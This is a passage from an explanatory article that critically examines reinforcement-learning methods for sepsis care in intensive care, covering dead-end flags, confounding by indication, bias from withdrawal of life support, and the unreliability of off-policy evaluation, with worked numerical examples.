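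The outcome labels are also imprecise. Patients count as non-survivors only if they died within 48 hours of their last observation, and the records stop at most 48 hours after the onset of sepsis. A patient who died on the sixth day would therefore count as a survivor, and flagging them would count as a false alarm.

### The claim that 12% of treatments were harmful

According to MIT News' *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, the model classified about 12% of treatments given to patients who died as detrimental. That figure comes from a single time step, 24 hours before the end, when 30 of 246 non-survivors were receiving a red-flagged treatment. The figure at 48 hours before the end was 2.7%.

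A red flag on a treatment doesn't show that the treatment did harm, because Q_D measures the risk of death after a treatment, and that risk is high for a very sick patient whatever the doctor does. If all 25 treatments have a Q_D of −0.6, the one the patient got has a red flag, but switching to another wouldn't help. At 24 hours, 26 non-survivors were in a red-flag state, which means that at least 13 of the 25 treatments were past the threshold in each network. Most of them are probably among the 30 whose treatment had a flag. Showing harm would require comparing the treatment with the alternatives for the same patient.

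*Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, a Microsoft blog post by members of the research team, goes further than this. It cites the 2.7%, and a figure close to 10% with looser thresholds, alongside the more than 200,000 people who die of sepsis each year in US hospitals. It suggests that any reduction could possibly save tens of thousands. But 2.7% of 200,000 is 5,400 and 10% is 20,000, and those are the patients the method classifies as close to beyond saving. To save them, doctors would have to act before the flag and know which treatment to give instead.

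### What happened around the first flag

The researchers' best evidence that treatment mattered comes from aligning patients' records at the first flag, red or yellow. They included every test-set patient with at least 24 hours of records before that flag and 16 hours after it. Of these patients, 77 survived and 74 died, so a patient in this selected group had about an even chance of surviving after a first flag.

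Before the flag, survivors and non-survivors had similar average SOFA scores and similar estimated values. Afterwards both groups improved slightly, and then the non-survivors got much worse while the survivors continued to recover. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that this "rejects the argument that survivors and nonsurvivors are inherently different". They think the patients reached a critical point, and the choice of treatment may have helped determine who survived.

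The similarity in estimated values means little, because the selection largely guarantees it: every patient in both groups first crosses the thresholds at the first flag. The similar SOFA scores are better evidence, since SOFA isn't part of the flagging rule (though it is one of the 44 measurements). They make it less likely that the non-survivors had more organ failure all along. But two patients with a SOFA score of 9 can have very different prospects if one has advanced cancer, and the researchers list illnesses from before admission as something to add. Averages over about 75 people can also hide large differences between individuals.

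They also report that 89.3% of non-survivors had no flag during the first eight hours of their stay, and take this to suggest that the patients weren't beyond saving when they arrived. That may well be true, but the missing flags are poor evidence for it, because the method also failed to put a red flag on most non-survivors a day before their stay ended.

The treatments patients got looked less safe than the ones the networks rated safest. To avoid relying on the single highest estimate, the researchers also compared the actual treatment with the fifth-best of the 25, which still looked clearly safer, even for patients who recovered. However, the fifth-best estimate is also likely to be too high. If all 25 treatments were equally good and the estimates differed only by random error, the fifth-highest would be about 0.9 standard deviations above the average. Some of the gap would therefore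 appear even if every doctor had chosen perfectly.

It is also doubtful that the model's flag comes before doctors notice a problem. In MIT News, Killian says the model is almost eight hours ahead of a doctor in recognizing that a patient is deteriorating. In the study, the estimated values did reach a turning point 4 to 8 hours before the flag, but doctors also drastically increased fluids and vasopressors at that point. They had presumably noticed that something was wrong, so on this evidence the flag typically came several hours after they reacted. A more sensitive threshold could give an earlier warning, but with more false alarms.

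The rise in doses also makes it hard to tell whether the treatment caused what followed. Doctors give more vasopressor when blood pressure is falling, so high doses would be associated with bad outcomes even if the drug helped. The next section covers this problem, called confounding by indication.

### DistDeD on newer records

Killian and colleagues tested DistDeD, which judges each treatment by the worst part of its estimated outcomes, using records from 6,188 medical intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, 13.5% of whom died. They used hourly windows, retrained the original method on the same data, and tested both methods on 167 non-survivors and about 1,070 survivors.

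A patient counted as flagged if their state crossed the thresholds at any time during the recorded stay. This is closer to what a ward would experience than flag rates at a fixed time before death. The thresholds were −0.15 and 0.85 for the original method (its yellow flag) and −0.5 and 0.5 for DistDeD. DistDeD averages over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so α = 1 gives the ordinary average. The counts below are calculated from the percentage of patients each method missed.

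| Method | Non-survivors flagged | Survivors flagged | Share of flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68 | 118 | 37% |
| DistDeD, α = 1 | 97 | 175 | 36% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.5 | 129 | 364 | 26% |
| DistDeD, α = 0.1 | 152 | 745 | 17% |

The original method missed 99 of the 167 patients who died. DistDeD with α = 0.1 missed only 15, but it flagged 72% of all patients. Of those it flagged, 17% died, compared with 13.5% of the whole group, so a flag was very weak evidence that a patient would die.

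The main claim about DistDeD is that it gives a warning 10 hours earlier on average than the original method. Killian and colleagues found that this lead was very similar for survivors and non-survivors, as one would expect if much of it came from a more sensitive alarm. Comparing lead times when both methods flag the same share of survivors would settle the question, but they don't report that comparison.

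The area under the ROC curve (AUC) compares the methods across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen non-survivor gets a worse score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The original method scored 0.66, or 0.77 with the conservative penalty added, and DistDeD scored 0.79.

DistDeD is clearly the better predictor on these data, but the result is sensitive to the settings. DistDeD did worse than the original method when the conservative penalty was more than about six times its tuned weight. When the researchers trained it on random subsets of the data, the AUC was 0.68 with a tenth of the patients, 0.70 with three quarters and 0.79 with all of them. The jump from 0.70 to 0.79 is odd if only the amount of data changed, and may have occurred because the researchers had tuned the settings on the full dataset.

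Neither group reports whether its flags predict death better than the SOFA score or an ordinary mortality model. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the estimated values change more sharply than SOFA and vary less between patients, and that a model trained only to predict outcomes lacks the mathematical guarantees of Q_D. But those guarantees apply to exact values, and a doctor choosing between warning systems would want them tested on the same patients.

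### Septic shock, and the lack of tests elsewhere

Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Raising High-Risk Awareness in Hemodynamic Treatment with Reinforcement Learning for Septic Shock*, applied the original method to a sicker group. Their 7,792 patients from MIMIC-IV all had septic shock, and 24.7% died in hospital. They flagged treatments at thresholds of −0.16 and 0.84, and tested the method on 1,169 survivors and 390 non-survivors. If the percentages refer to all of these patients, the counts are:

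| Hours before the end | Non-survivors on a flagged treatment | Survivors on a flagged treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 18 (4.5%) | 12 (1.0%) |
| 24 | 32 (8.3%) | 8 (0.7%) |
| 8 | 76 (19.5%) | 16 (1.4%) |
| 4 | 116 (29.7%) | 25 (2.1%) |

As in the first study, flags were rare early on and more common towards the end. The agreement is encouraging, but Yang and colleagues tuned their thresholds on the test patients, so these rates are optimistic too. Their records stop 48 hours after the start of shock, while the median non-survivor spent 4.5 days in intensive care. For many non-survivors, 24 hours before the end of the record must therefore have been days before death, which may be why so few had a flag by then.

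Yang and colleagues also describe a patient who got a high dose of vasopressor to stop a fall in blood pressure. The patient's heart rate and SOFA score then worsened quickly, and the alarm went off. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can warn of high-risk treatment, but it's at least as likely that the patient was already collapsing and the dose was a response.

Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the method at another hospital or have clinicians review the treatments it advised against. In 2021 they told MIT News that they hoped to try it on data from other hospitals, and in 2023 Killian and colleagues mentioned ongoing work with clinicians. No results from either effort seem to have appeared. So there is no evidence yet that the thresholds or flag rates would hold where doctors treat sepsis differently.

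### "Patients like this died" and "nothing could have saved them"

The studies give reasonable evidence that patients with a red flag were much more likely to die than other patients. More records of the same kind can't establish the stronger claim that these patients were in a dead end.

The method is limited by the lack of outcomes for treatments that patients in a state never received, which the previous section described. The 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses also leave out most of what doctors can do for sepsis, including a change of antibiotic, an operation to remove infected tissue, dialysis and a different ventilator setting. At best, the method could show that no dose of fluid or vasopressor would have helped, given the rest of the patient's care.

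The other reason is that people decide when treatment ends. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop life support because doctors and family expect the patient to die, or because the patient wouldn't want to live in the condition that recovery would bring. The patient's death then appears to confirm the expectation, even if it was wrong. Wilkinson (2009) points out in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in intensive care* that this makes it extremely difficult to find out how many patients would die if all of them received full treatment.

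Suppose 100 patients are in the same state and full treatment would save 30 of them. Doctors think the outlook is hopeless and withdraw life support from 60, all of whom die. If the decision was unrelated to who could recover, 12 of the other 40 live. The recorded death rate is 88%, but it would have been 70% if all 100 had received full treatment. If doctors had withdrawn life support from everyone, the recorded rate would be 100%, and the state would look like a dead end even though 30 patients could have lived.

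The published dead-end studies are open to this error. Fatemi and colleagues define death as the last recorded point before an imminent death, including when staff disconnect life support or a patient asks for treatment to stop. The program then links the death to whatever the patient was receiving in the last window. If someone on the maximum dose of vasopressor dies after the family chooses comfort care (treatment to relieve suffering, not prolong life), the program records a death after a maximum dose and may learn that the dose is deadly, even though the death resulted from stopping it.

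The nursing notes that they publish for three non-survivors show how common this might be. They present the notes as confirmation that dead ends exist, but withdrawal comes up in all three cases:

- For the first patient, the estimated values dropped in the same four-hour window in which a nurse raised the possibility of comfort care, pending a visit from the patient's brother. The family was still undecided when the notes end.
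- The second patient was on the maximum dose of vasopressor and on a ventilator, though a nurse had just noted some improvement in the acid level of the blood. Eight hours later the family asked for comfort care, and the patient died soon afterwards.
- Staff planned to take the third patient off the ventilator and move to comfort care.

These patients were extremely ill, and the decisions may well have been right. But the notes are evidence of what staff and families expected, not proof that no treatment would have worked. The studies don't report how many deaths in their data followed such decisions, so the size of the error is unknown.

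It could also vary between hospitals. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy*, reports that rates of withdrawal after severe brain injury differ widely among hospitals. If the same is true of sepsis, a program trained on records from hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment early would predict worse outcomes than one trained where they continue, even if the patients were identical.

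Researchers could look for comfort-care orders in the records and treat those deaths separately, but each way of doing so has a drawback. Leaving the patients out removes many of the sickest, so severe states would look safer than they are. Counting them as ordinary deaths keeps the error. Asking experts to estimate who would have lived replaces the outcome with another prediction. Training the system in all three ways would still be useful, because a flag that appears only when withdrawals count as deaths would deserve little trust. Researchers can't avoid the choice by forbidding withdrawal because, as Radboudumc's *Bias in research on neuroprognostication* notes, some patients would then be kept alive in conditions they would never have accepted.

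### What happens if doctors believe the flags

The error so far comes from doctors' own expectations, but using the system could add to it. Suppose red flags persuaded doctors to withdraw life support from 90 of the 100 patients instead of 60. Only three would survive, and the recorded death rate would rise from 88% to 97%. The flags would look more accurate, although nine more people had died. If the hospital then retrained the system on these records, its estimates would become even more pessimistic. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes both this kind of loop and the opposite one, in which a useful prediction looks wrong because it led to treatment that worked.

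Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the method on its own to deny treatment. They write that the flags reflect errors and biases in the training data, and that a red flag should prompt immediate attention to the patient. Killian and colleagues repeat the warning for DistDeD. The Microsoft post adds that the method isn't for clinical use and that its effect on care and patients' outcomes hasn't been studied.

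This advice is right and fits the evidence, since a flag that roughly ranks patients by risk is a reason to look again at a patient. But it doesn't make the flags more accurate, and staff on a busy ward may not follow it. Doctors and families already have to decide when to stop treatment, and a red flag from a system built to find "dead ends" could easily influence them even if no one uses it in isolation. A more neutral name, such as "high risk under past care", would describe what the records support. It would also help to keep the flags out of discussions about limiting treatment until a trial has tested how doctors respond to them.

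## Confounding in treatment records

Doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. This makes treatments look more dangerous than they are, a distortion known as *confounding by indication*. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild patients, and its doctors gave a drug to 800 of the severe patients and 200 of the mild ones:

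| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 410 (41%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

The drug lowers mortality in both groups, yet treated patients died twice as often as untreated ones because 80% of the treated patients were severely ill. Mortality would have been 27.5%, halfway between 50% and 5%, if doctors had treated everyone, compared with 35% if they had treated nobody.

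Anyone who knows which patients were severely ill can do this calculation. But if the state doesn't include severity, a program can learn only from the bottom row, and it will advise against a drug that would save 7.5 patients in every 100.

### When treatment changes severity

In intensive care, doctors make many decisions about the same patient. How ill she is at hour 4 depends partly on what they gave her at hour 0 and affects what they give her next. This is called *time-varying confounding*, and the usual adjustment for severity doesn't remove it.

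Suppose doctors give the drug to half of 2,000 similar patients at hour 0, choosing roughly at random. By hour 4, 30% of the treated half are severe, compared with 70% of the untreated half. The doctors then treat 80% of severe and 20% of mild patients, and the death rates are the same as in the first table. True mortality is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5% = 18.5% if everyone gets the drug both times, and 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45% if nobody ever gets it.

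| Comparison | Drug both times | Drug never |
|---|---|---|
| True mortality if all patients got this care | 18.5% | 45% |
| Patients who happened to get this care | 33.4% | 28.4% |
| The same, severe at hour 4 only | 50% | 60% |
| The same, mild at hour 4 only | 5% | 10% |

In the second row, the drug looks harmful, as before. Comparing patients who were equally ill at hour 4 correctly shows a benefit, but of only 5 to 10 percentage points, when the true benefit is 26.5. The early dose works mainly by preventing patients from becoming severely ill, and a comparison within each severity group leaves out that effect. An analyst therefore has to adjust for severity at hour 4 when judging the second dose, but not when judging the first.

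Q-learning handles this correctly because it treats severity at hour 4 as part of the current state when estimating the value of the second dose, and as part of the next state when estimating the value of the first. This is an advantage over ordinary regression on the same records, but it only works if the state includes everything relevant that the doctors were responding to.

### What intensive-care records leave out

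Formally, that condition is the assumption of *no unmeasured confounding*, or sequential ignorability. At every step, among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice must be unrelated to how each patient would do under any possible course of treatment, as it would be if the doctor had chosen at random. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) consider this assumption almost always false when researchers don't know exactly how the decisions were made.

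It is hard to believe for sepsis, because the usual datasets lack several things that doctors act on:

- **How the patient looks.** Patients who get a vasopressor because they look grey are sicker than their numbers suggest, so the drug looks worse than it is.
- **Goals of care.** Stopping life support can make the maximum dose look deadly. If a patient refuses vasopressors from the start and dies, withholding them looks deadly instead.
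- **Control of the infection's source.** Once a surgeon has drained an abscess, the patient often improves and needs less vasopressor. Without a record of the operation, the program may credit her recovery to the low dose.
- **Earlier illnesses.** Namkoong and colleagues give the example of undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. It also makes death more likely, so some of the harm that seems to come from late antibiotics may come from the heart.

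Researchers could recover some of this information from nursing notes. But the biases point in different directions, so assuming that every treatment is a little better than it looks would not correct for the rest.

### Reweighting patients, and checking the result

*Inverse probability weighting* corrects for recorded confounders. It weights each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment she got, given her recorded history. In the first table, a treated severe patient gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and a treated mild patient gets 1/0.2 = 5. The 400 deaths among treated severe patients then count as 500, and the 10 among treated mild patients count as 50. That gives 550 deaths in a weighted group of 2,000, which is the correct death rate of 27.5%.

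With several decisions, one multiplies the probabilities. A patient who got the drug both times and was mild at hour 4 has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10, while one who was severe has a weight of 2.5. This gives the correct 18.5%. The price is that over 18 decisions the weights can become enormous, so that a few patients determine the result. (The importance weights in off-policy evaluation have the same problem.)

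If the weights are right, patients who got different treatments should look alike on every recorded measurement after weighting. Medical statisticians check this routinely, but Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) found no earlier study in the field that had done so, so they ran the check on the standard sepsis problem in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*.

The groups were not balanced by the usual test, which requires a standardised difference below 0.25. On test patients, weighting made the groups more alike for roughly the first two steps, then less alike than without weighting. When Spear and colleagues considered only the five fluid levels, weighting helped for about four steps. Two common remedies, capping the weights and rescaling them, seemed to restore balance, but late in the stay they made nearly all weights equal, which amounts to not weighting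 the patients.

Spear and colleagues conclude that either the published policies are at high risk of bias or the check fails over so many steps. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the failure, since some weighted values became too large for the computer to store. That isn't reassuring, because the check then can't show that the patients were comparable.

They also present balance as a test for hidden confounding, which seems too optimistic. Suppose the first table's records omit severity. Half of all patients got the drug, so everyone gets a weight of 2. Age and sex may balance perfectly, while the estimate is still 41% against 20%. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation. Balance on the true confounders closely tracked the error in the estimated treatment effect, but balance on the distorted versions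 that an analyst would have predicted it only weakly.

### Bounds under limited hidden confounding

If researchers can't rule out hidden confounders, they can ask how strong these would have to be to change the conclusion. Namkoong and colleagues limit that strength with a number, Γ (gamma). For two patients with the same recorded history, hidden confounders can multiply the odds of getting one treatment instead of another by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the first table, the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so if severity were unrecorded, Γ would be 16.

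Even a small Γ causes large errors when the confounding affects every decision. Suppose a coin toss at admission determines whether each patient will live, and the drug does nothing. The doctors have a slight hint of the result, so at each step they give the drug to 59% of those who will live and 41% of those who won't, which corresponds to a Γ of 2. Survival is then 59% among patients who get the drug once, 85% among those who get it at five steps in a row, and 99.8% among those who get it at 18. Even with unlimited records, the standard estimate would be that always giving the drug saves nearly everyone.

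Namkoong and colleagues therefore restrict the problem to a single confounded decision. They look for the lowest and highest values a policy could have, given the records and the chosen Γ, and check whether one policy is still better in the worst case. They tested this on simulated sepsis patients, for whom the right answer is known. The confounded decision was whether to give antibiotics at the start. Each simulation had at most five steps, and decisions after the first depended only on recorded measurements.

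With a true Γ of 2, standard methods exaggerated the advantage of antibiotics. When the researchers strengthened the hidden factor, raising the true Γ to 5, their bounds still favoured antibiotics for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, whereas a simpler bound became inconclusive at 1.75. So the method can confirm a correct conclusion despite strong confounding, but only if the analyst knows which decision the hidden factor affected and chooses a realistic Γ. A single confounded decision may be plausible for the first antibiotic, but not for vasopressors, which doctors adjust throughout the stay while looking at the patient.

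Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, allow hidden confounders at every step, provided that they are "memoryless", meaning that they don't depend on the past once the current recorded state is known. Researchers can partly test this condition, because if it holds, the recorded states should satisfy the Markov assumption. The condition probably fails for some of the most important confounders in sepsis, such as an undrained abscess or a wish to avoid life support, because these last for days. In such cases, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise researchers to collect better data or use a different kind of model.

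In their simulations, one program treated confounded records as reliable and then continued to learn by trial and error. Over 250 attempts, its total loss compared with the best policy was more than ten times that of a program that started with no records. A program that used the records only through the bounds lost less than half as much as the one without records.

### E-values

The *E-value* is a simpler measure of the same kind, for a single comparison. It is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole result. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

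E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

If RR is below 1, one first replaces it with 1/RR.

In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, de Nadal (2026) examined the records of 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to add vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 micrograms per kg per minute. Hospital mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they didn't. After adjustment for the SOFA score and other recorded factors, the odds of death were 2.27 times as high when doctors didn't follow the protocol (95% interval 1.08 to 4.85).

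An odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio when the outcome is common. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* therefore recommends taking its square root if at least 15% of patients have the outcome. The calculation is:

1. RR ≈ √2.27 = 1.51.
2. E = 1.51 + √(1.51 × 0.51) = 2.38.
3. For the end of the interval nearest to no effect, RR ≈ √1.08 = 1.04, and E = 1.04 + √(1.04 × 0.04) = 1.24.

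Without the square root, the first E-value would have been 3.97, which makes the result look much sturdier than it is.

An unrecorded factor with risk ratios of 2.38 for both non-adherence and death could therefore explain the whole association, and one with ratios of 1.24 could make it statistically uncertain. Factors this strong are plausible in septic shock. In the first table, severe illness was four times as common among treated patients and multiplied the risk of death by at least six. De Nadal says that confounding by indication could explain the result, and doesn't claim that following the protocol saved lives.

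A high E-value can be misleading too. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used a Korean registry to learn a policy for choosing drugs to prevent further strokes. With disability after one year as the reward, the policy seemed to beat the doctors by 0.0133 (p = 0.001), with an E-value of 11.4. Rhee then adjusted each patient's reward by subtracting the outcome that a model had predicted from their condition before treatment, and the gain changed to −0.0004.

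In principle, this subtraction changes every policy's value by the same amount, so a real gain should have remained. Rhee's explanation is that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients were to begin with, a problem that E-values don't address. The E-value is also doubtful because Rhee calculated the risk ratio by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential, so even a tiny gain can have a high E-value if the estimate is precise. This gain was equivalent to only 0.08 points on a disability scale from 0 to 6.

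### Negative controls, instruments and proxies

A *negative control* is a comparison in which the true effect should be zero. For sepsis, researchers could check whether high vasopressor doses are associated with cancer diagnosed before admission, among patients in the same state. The drug can't have caused the cancer, so an association would mean that the state leaves out something about who gets high doses. Researchers can also repeat the analysis with a different treatment. *The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations with the risk of developing dementia* repeated its shingles vaccination analysis for flu vaccination, to see how much of the apparent protection might come from the kind of people who get vaccinated. Negative controls take little extra work, but they only detect confounders that also affect the control.

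An *instrument* is something that changes the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose patients arrive at random times, and 60% get an early vasopressor when doctor A is on duty, compared with 40% when doctor B is. If mortality is 26% under A and 28% under B, treating 20 more patients in every 100 prevented 2 deaths. The drug therefore lowers mortality by 2/20, or 10 percentage points, among patients whose treatment depended on the doctor. This method works even if nobody recorded severity, but it fails if A also gives antibiotics sooner. A policy with 18 decisions also needs an instrument that affects all of them. Rhee tried an instrument in the stroke data and rejected it because it could affect outcomes in other ways.

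*Proxy variables* are recorded traces of something hidden. For example, frequent lactate tests are a trace of a doctor's worry. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) use a related idea in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* to fill in missing rewards, with the patient's next state as the proxy. They tested it on MIMIC-III sepsis data.

Suppose the reward is +1 or −1, and the next state is "stable" after 80% of good rewards and 30% of bad ones. A missing reward can be replaced with one number if the next state is stable and another if it isn't, chosen so that they average +1 after a good reward and −1 after a bad one. These numbers are 1.8 and −2.2. If the next state is a weaker proxy, stable after 80% of good rewards and 70% of bad ones, the numbers become 5 and −15, so small errors in the data have large effects. If the percentages are equal, no such numbers exist. For hidden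 confounders, the proxies must similarly carry enough information about the unmeasured confounders, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that researchers can't verify that they do.

### An audit of policies that copy harmful patterns

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026), presented at the annual symposium of the American Medical Informatics Association, examines how hidden goals of care might affect a learned policy. Doctors reduce vasopressors when a patient is recovering, but also when a patient is dying and has moved to comfort care. Ren and Liao's data have no label to tell these cases apart, so a program might learn to reduce treatment when a patient gets much worse, which they call "toxic mimicry". In the studies they cite, the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from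 0% to 84%.

They compared two systems trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT learns to reproduce doctors' doses from the patient's measurements and earlier doses. HCT-RL, their own design, doesn't receive the earlier doses and learns partly from rewards, with the penalty from conservative Q-learning. MedDT looked better by the usual measures. Its doses were much closer to the doctors' (a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742), and its estimated value was slightly higher (65.3 against 63.4).

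Ren and Liao then changed the patients' measurements artificially and watched how the recommended doses responded:

| Change to the measurements | Sensible response | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in creatinine, a kidney measurement | Hardly any change | Average change of 0.060 | Average change of 0.032 |
| Lactate set to 15 levels, from low to extremely high | More treatment | Fell by about 15%, then partly recovered | Rose steadily by about 10% |
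| Blood pressure lowered, either alone or with rising heart rate and lactate | A steeper increase in vasopressor when all three get worse | Almost the same increase | A steeper increase |

They repeated the first and third tests on MIMIC-IV without retraining. There, MedDT recommended less vasopressor when all three measurements worsened than when only blood pressure fell.

This kind of audit is valuable because it can catch dangerous advice without estimating how patients would have fared under it. A policy that treats patients less as their shock deepens shouldn't be used on a ward, however well it scores. But the study doesn't establish that comfort care caused the problem, because Ren and Liao didn't identify comfort-care patients or retrain MedDT without them. Impossible patient data may also have distorted MedDT's advice, since the lactate test raised lactate to extreme levels but left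 everything else, including the earlier doses, unchanged.

The lactate test also combined fluid and vasopressor into one number, so it isn't clear which of them MedDT reduced. It's also unclear why HCT-RL did better. Ren and Liao credit part of the improvement to weights meant to reduce the influence of comfort care. But those weights are larger for treatments that were unusual for the patient's condition, so they would increase the influence of a rare withdrawal of treatment. Ren and Liao say that passing the audit isn't evidence of better outcomes, and that a policy that passes still needs testing on patients.

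### How a life-saving drug can get a red flag

Confounding is especially dangerous for a system that looks for dead ends, because doctors reserve some treatments for patients who are close to death. Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same recorded state, and 100 of them look grey, which nobody records. A high dose of vasopressor lowers mortality from 100% to 80% in the grey patients and from 10% to 5% in the others. Doctors give the high dose to 90 of the grey patients and 20 of the others.

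| | High dose | Deaths | No high dose | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| Not grey | 20 | 1 (5%) | 880 | 88 (10%) |
| In the records | 110 | 73 (66%) | 890 | 98 (11%) |

If these deaths follow directly from the treatment, the program estimates a Q_D of −0.66 for the high dose and −0.11 for the alternative. The high dose is well past the threshold for a red flag, even though giving it to all 1,000 patients would lower mortality from 19% to 12.5%. If the doctors followed the flag and withheld the drug from the 110 patients who got it, deaths among them would be expected to rise from 73 to 92.

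The safeguards in dead-end discovery don't help here, because even a perfect estimate of the risk in the records would be wrong about the drug's effect. The second network, for Q_R, learns from the same patients and would also flag the high dose. DistDeD's conservative penalty would make this flag more likely, because doctors rarely give that dose.

### Signs that should raise suspicion

None of these signs proves that a result comes from confounding, but each is a reason not to act on it yet:

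- The system recommends less treatment as patients get sicker, or its warnings are mostly about treatments that doctors keep for the sickest patients.
- The advice changes a lot when researchers remove one measure of severity, such as lactate, from the state. If a recorded sign matters that much, an unrecorded one might too.
- A treatment appears to affect something that was already fixed when the patient got it.
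- Patients who got different treatments still differ after weighting, or they match only because the researchers capped the weights.
- The policy's advantage disappears when researchers subtract each patient's predicted outcome from the reward.
- A plausible hidden factor is stronger than the E-value or Γ at which the conclusion fails.
- The researchers don't discuss unrecorded factors at all. This is common: VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, cite a sample of 69 papers in which 52 had no such discussion.

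## Estimating a policy's value without using it

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how patients would do under a target policy, using the records of patients whose doctors treated them according to their own judgment. Most claims that a learned policy would save lives depend on such estimates. Hidden confounding can distort all of them. Even if the records contained every reason for every treatment, many published estimates would still be unreliable, because very few patients got the care the policy recommends.

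### Reweighting the patients

*Importance sampling* extends the inverse probability weighting of the previous section to any policy. Let π(a | s) be the target policy's probability of giving treatment a in state s, and μ(a | s) the doctors' probability. Each patient gets the weight

w = product over all steps of π(a | s) / μ(a | s),

and the estimated value of the policy is

V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / n,

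where G is a patient's return. A patient who received something the policy would never give has a weight of 0. A patient whose doctors made an unusual choice that the policy happens to recommend gets a large weight, because she stands in for many similar patients who received something else.

Suppose the return is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and only 6 of 100 patients received care that matched the policy. Five have a weight of 10 each, and four of those five survived. The sixth has a weight of 100. If she survived, the estimated survival rate is (40 + 100) / 100, or 140%. If she died, it is 40%. Importance sampling is correct on average over many datasets, provided that the probabilities assigned to the doctors' treatment choices are right, but researchers usually have only one dataset.

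*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights (150 here) instead of the number of patients. The estimate is then 93% if the sixth patient lived and 27% if she died. It can no longer exceed 100%, but the sixth patient still moves it by 67 percentage points. The method is also biased in small samples. For example, if only one patient matches, the estimate is her outcome, whatever her weight.

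The *per-decision* form uses the fact that a treatment can't affect a reward that came before it. It weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

V = sum over steps t of γᵗ × (sum of wₜrₜ over patients) / (sum of wₜ over patients).

Here wₜ is the product of a patient's ratios up to step t. This estimator makes better use of interim rewards, such as changes in the SOFA score. If the only reward is survival at the end, it needs the ratios from every step and loses this advantage.

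All three forms also depend on a model of how doctors choose treatments. If the model makes each of the doctors' probabilities 10% too low, a patient's weight after 18 steps is 6.7 times its correct value. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) keeps the probabilities away from zero by assuming that doctors choose at random 5% of the time. With the usual 25 treatments, no probability could then fall below 0.2%, but a single step could still multiply a weight by 500.

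### How quickly the data run out

Suppose a policy recommends one treatment at each step, and doctors choose the same one 70% of the time. Over 18 four-hour steps, 0.7¹⁸, or 0.16%, of patients would receive the recommended treatment at every step. That is about 16 patients out of 10,000, each with a weight of 1/0.7¹⁸, or about 614.

| How often doctors choose the policy's treatment | Full matches among 10,000 patients after 6 steps | After 18 steps |
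|---|---|---|
| 50% | 156 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 1,176 | 16 |
| 90% | 5,314 | 1,501 |
| 95% | 7,351 | 3,972 |

If 13 of the 16 patients survived, the 95% confidence interval for survival would run from 54% to 96%. A dataset of 10,000 patients would then be less informative about this policy than a very small trial.

The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

ESS = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

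If 16 patients have equal weights and everyone else has a weight of 0, the effective sample size (ESS) is 16. In the example with six matching patients, it is only 150² / (5 × 10² + 100²) ≈ 2.1, because one patient has a weight of 100 and the other five have weights of 10. Volkers, Smit and Krijthe use the ESS in *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation* to check how far they can trust importance sampling for ventilator settings. They find that the estimates become much less reliable when the learned policy differs greatly from the doctors' behaviour.

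This can happen even with an ordinary policy. Suppose a network imitates doctors imperfectly, and the ratio at each step is 1.5 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The average ratio is still 1, but over 18 steps the ESS of 500 patients falls to about 9. This helps explain why an ordinary imitation network in the study by Pei and colleagues had an ESS of 2.5.

The ESS can also be misleadingly high, because it is calculated only from patients who are in the data. If the policy relies on a treatment that doctors give to one patient in a hundred, a small test set may not contain anyone who got it. Without those patients' large weights, the ESS can look high. The average weight is a useful check, since it should be close to 1. If it is 0.4, much of what the policy would do is probably missing from the records.

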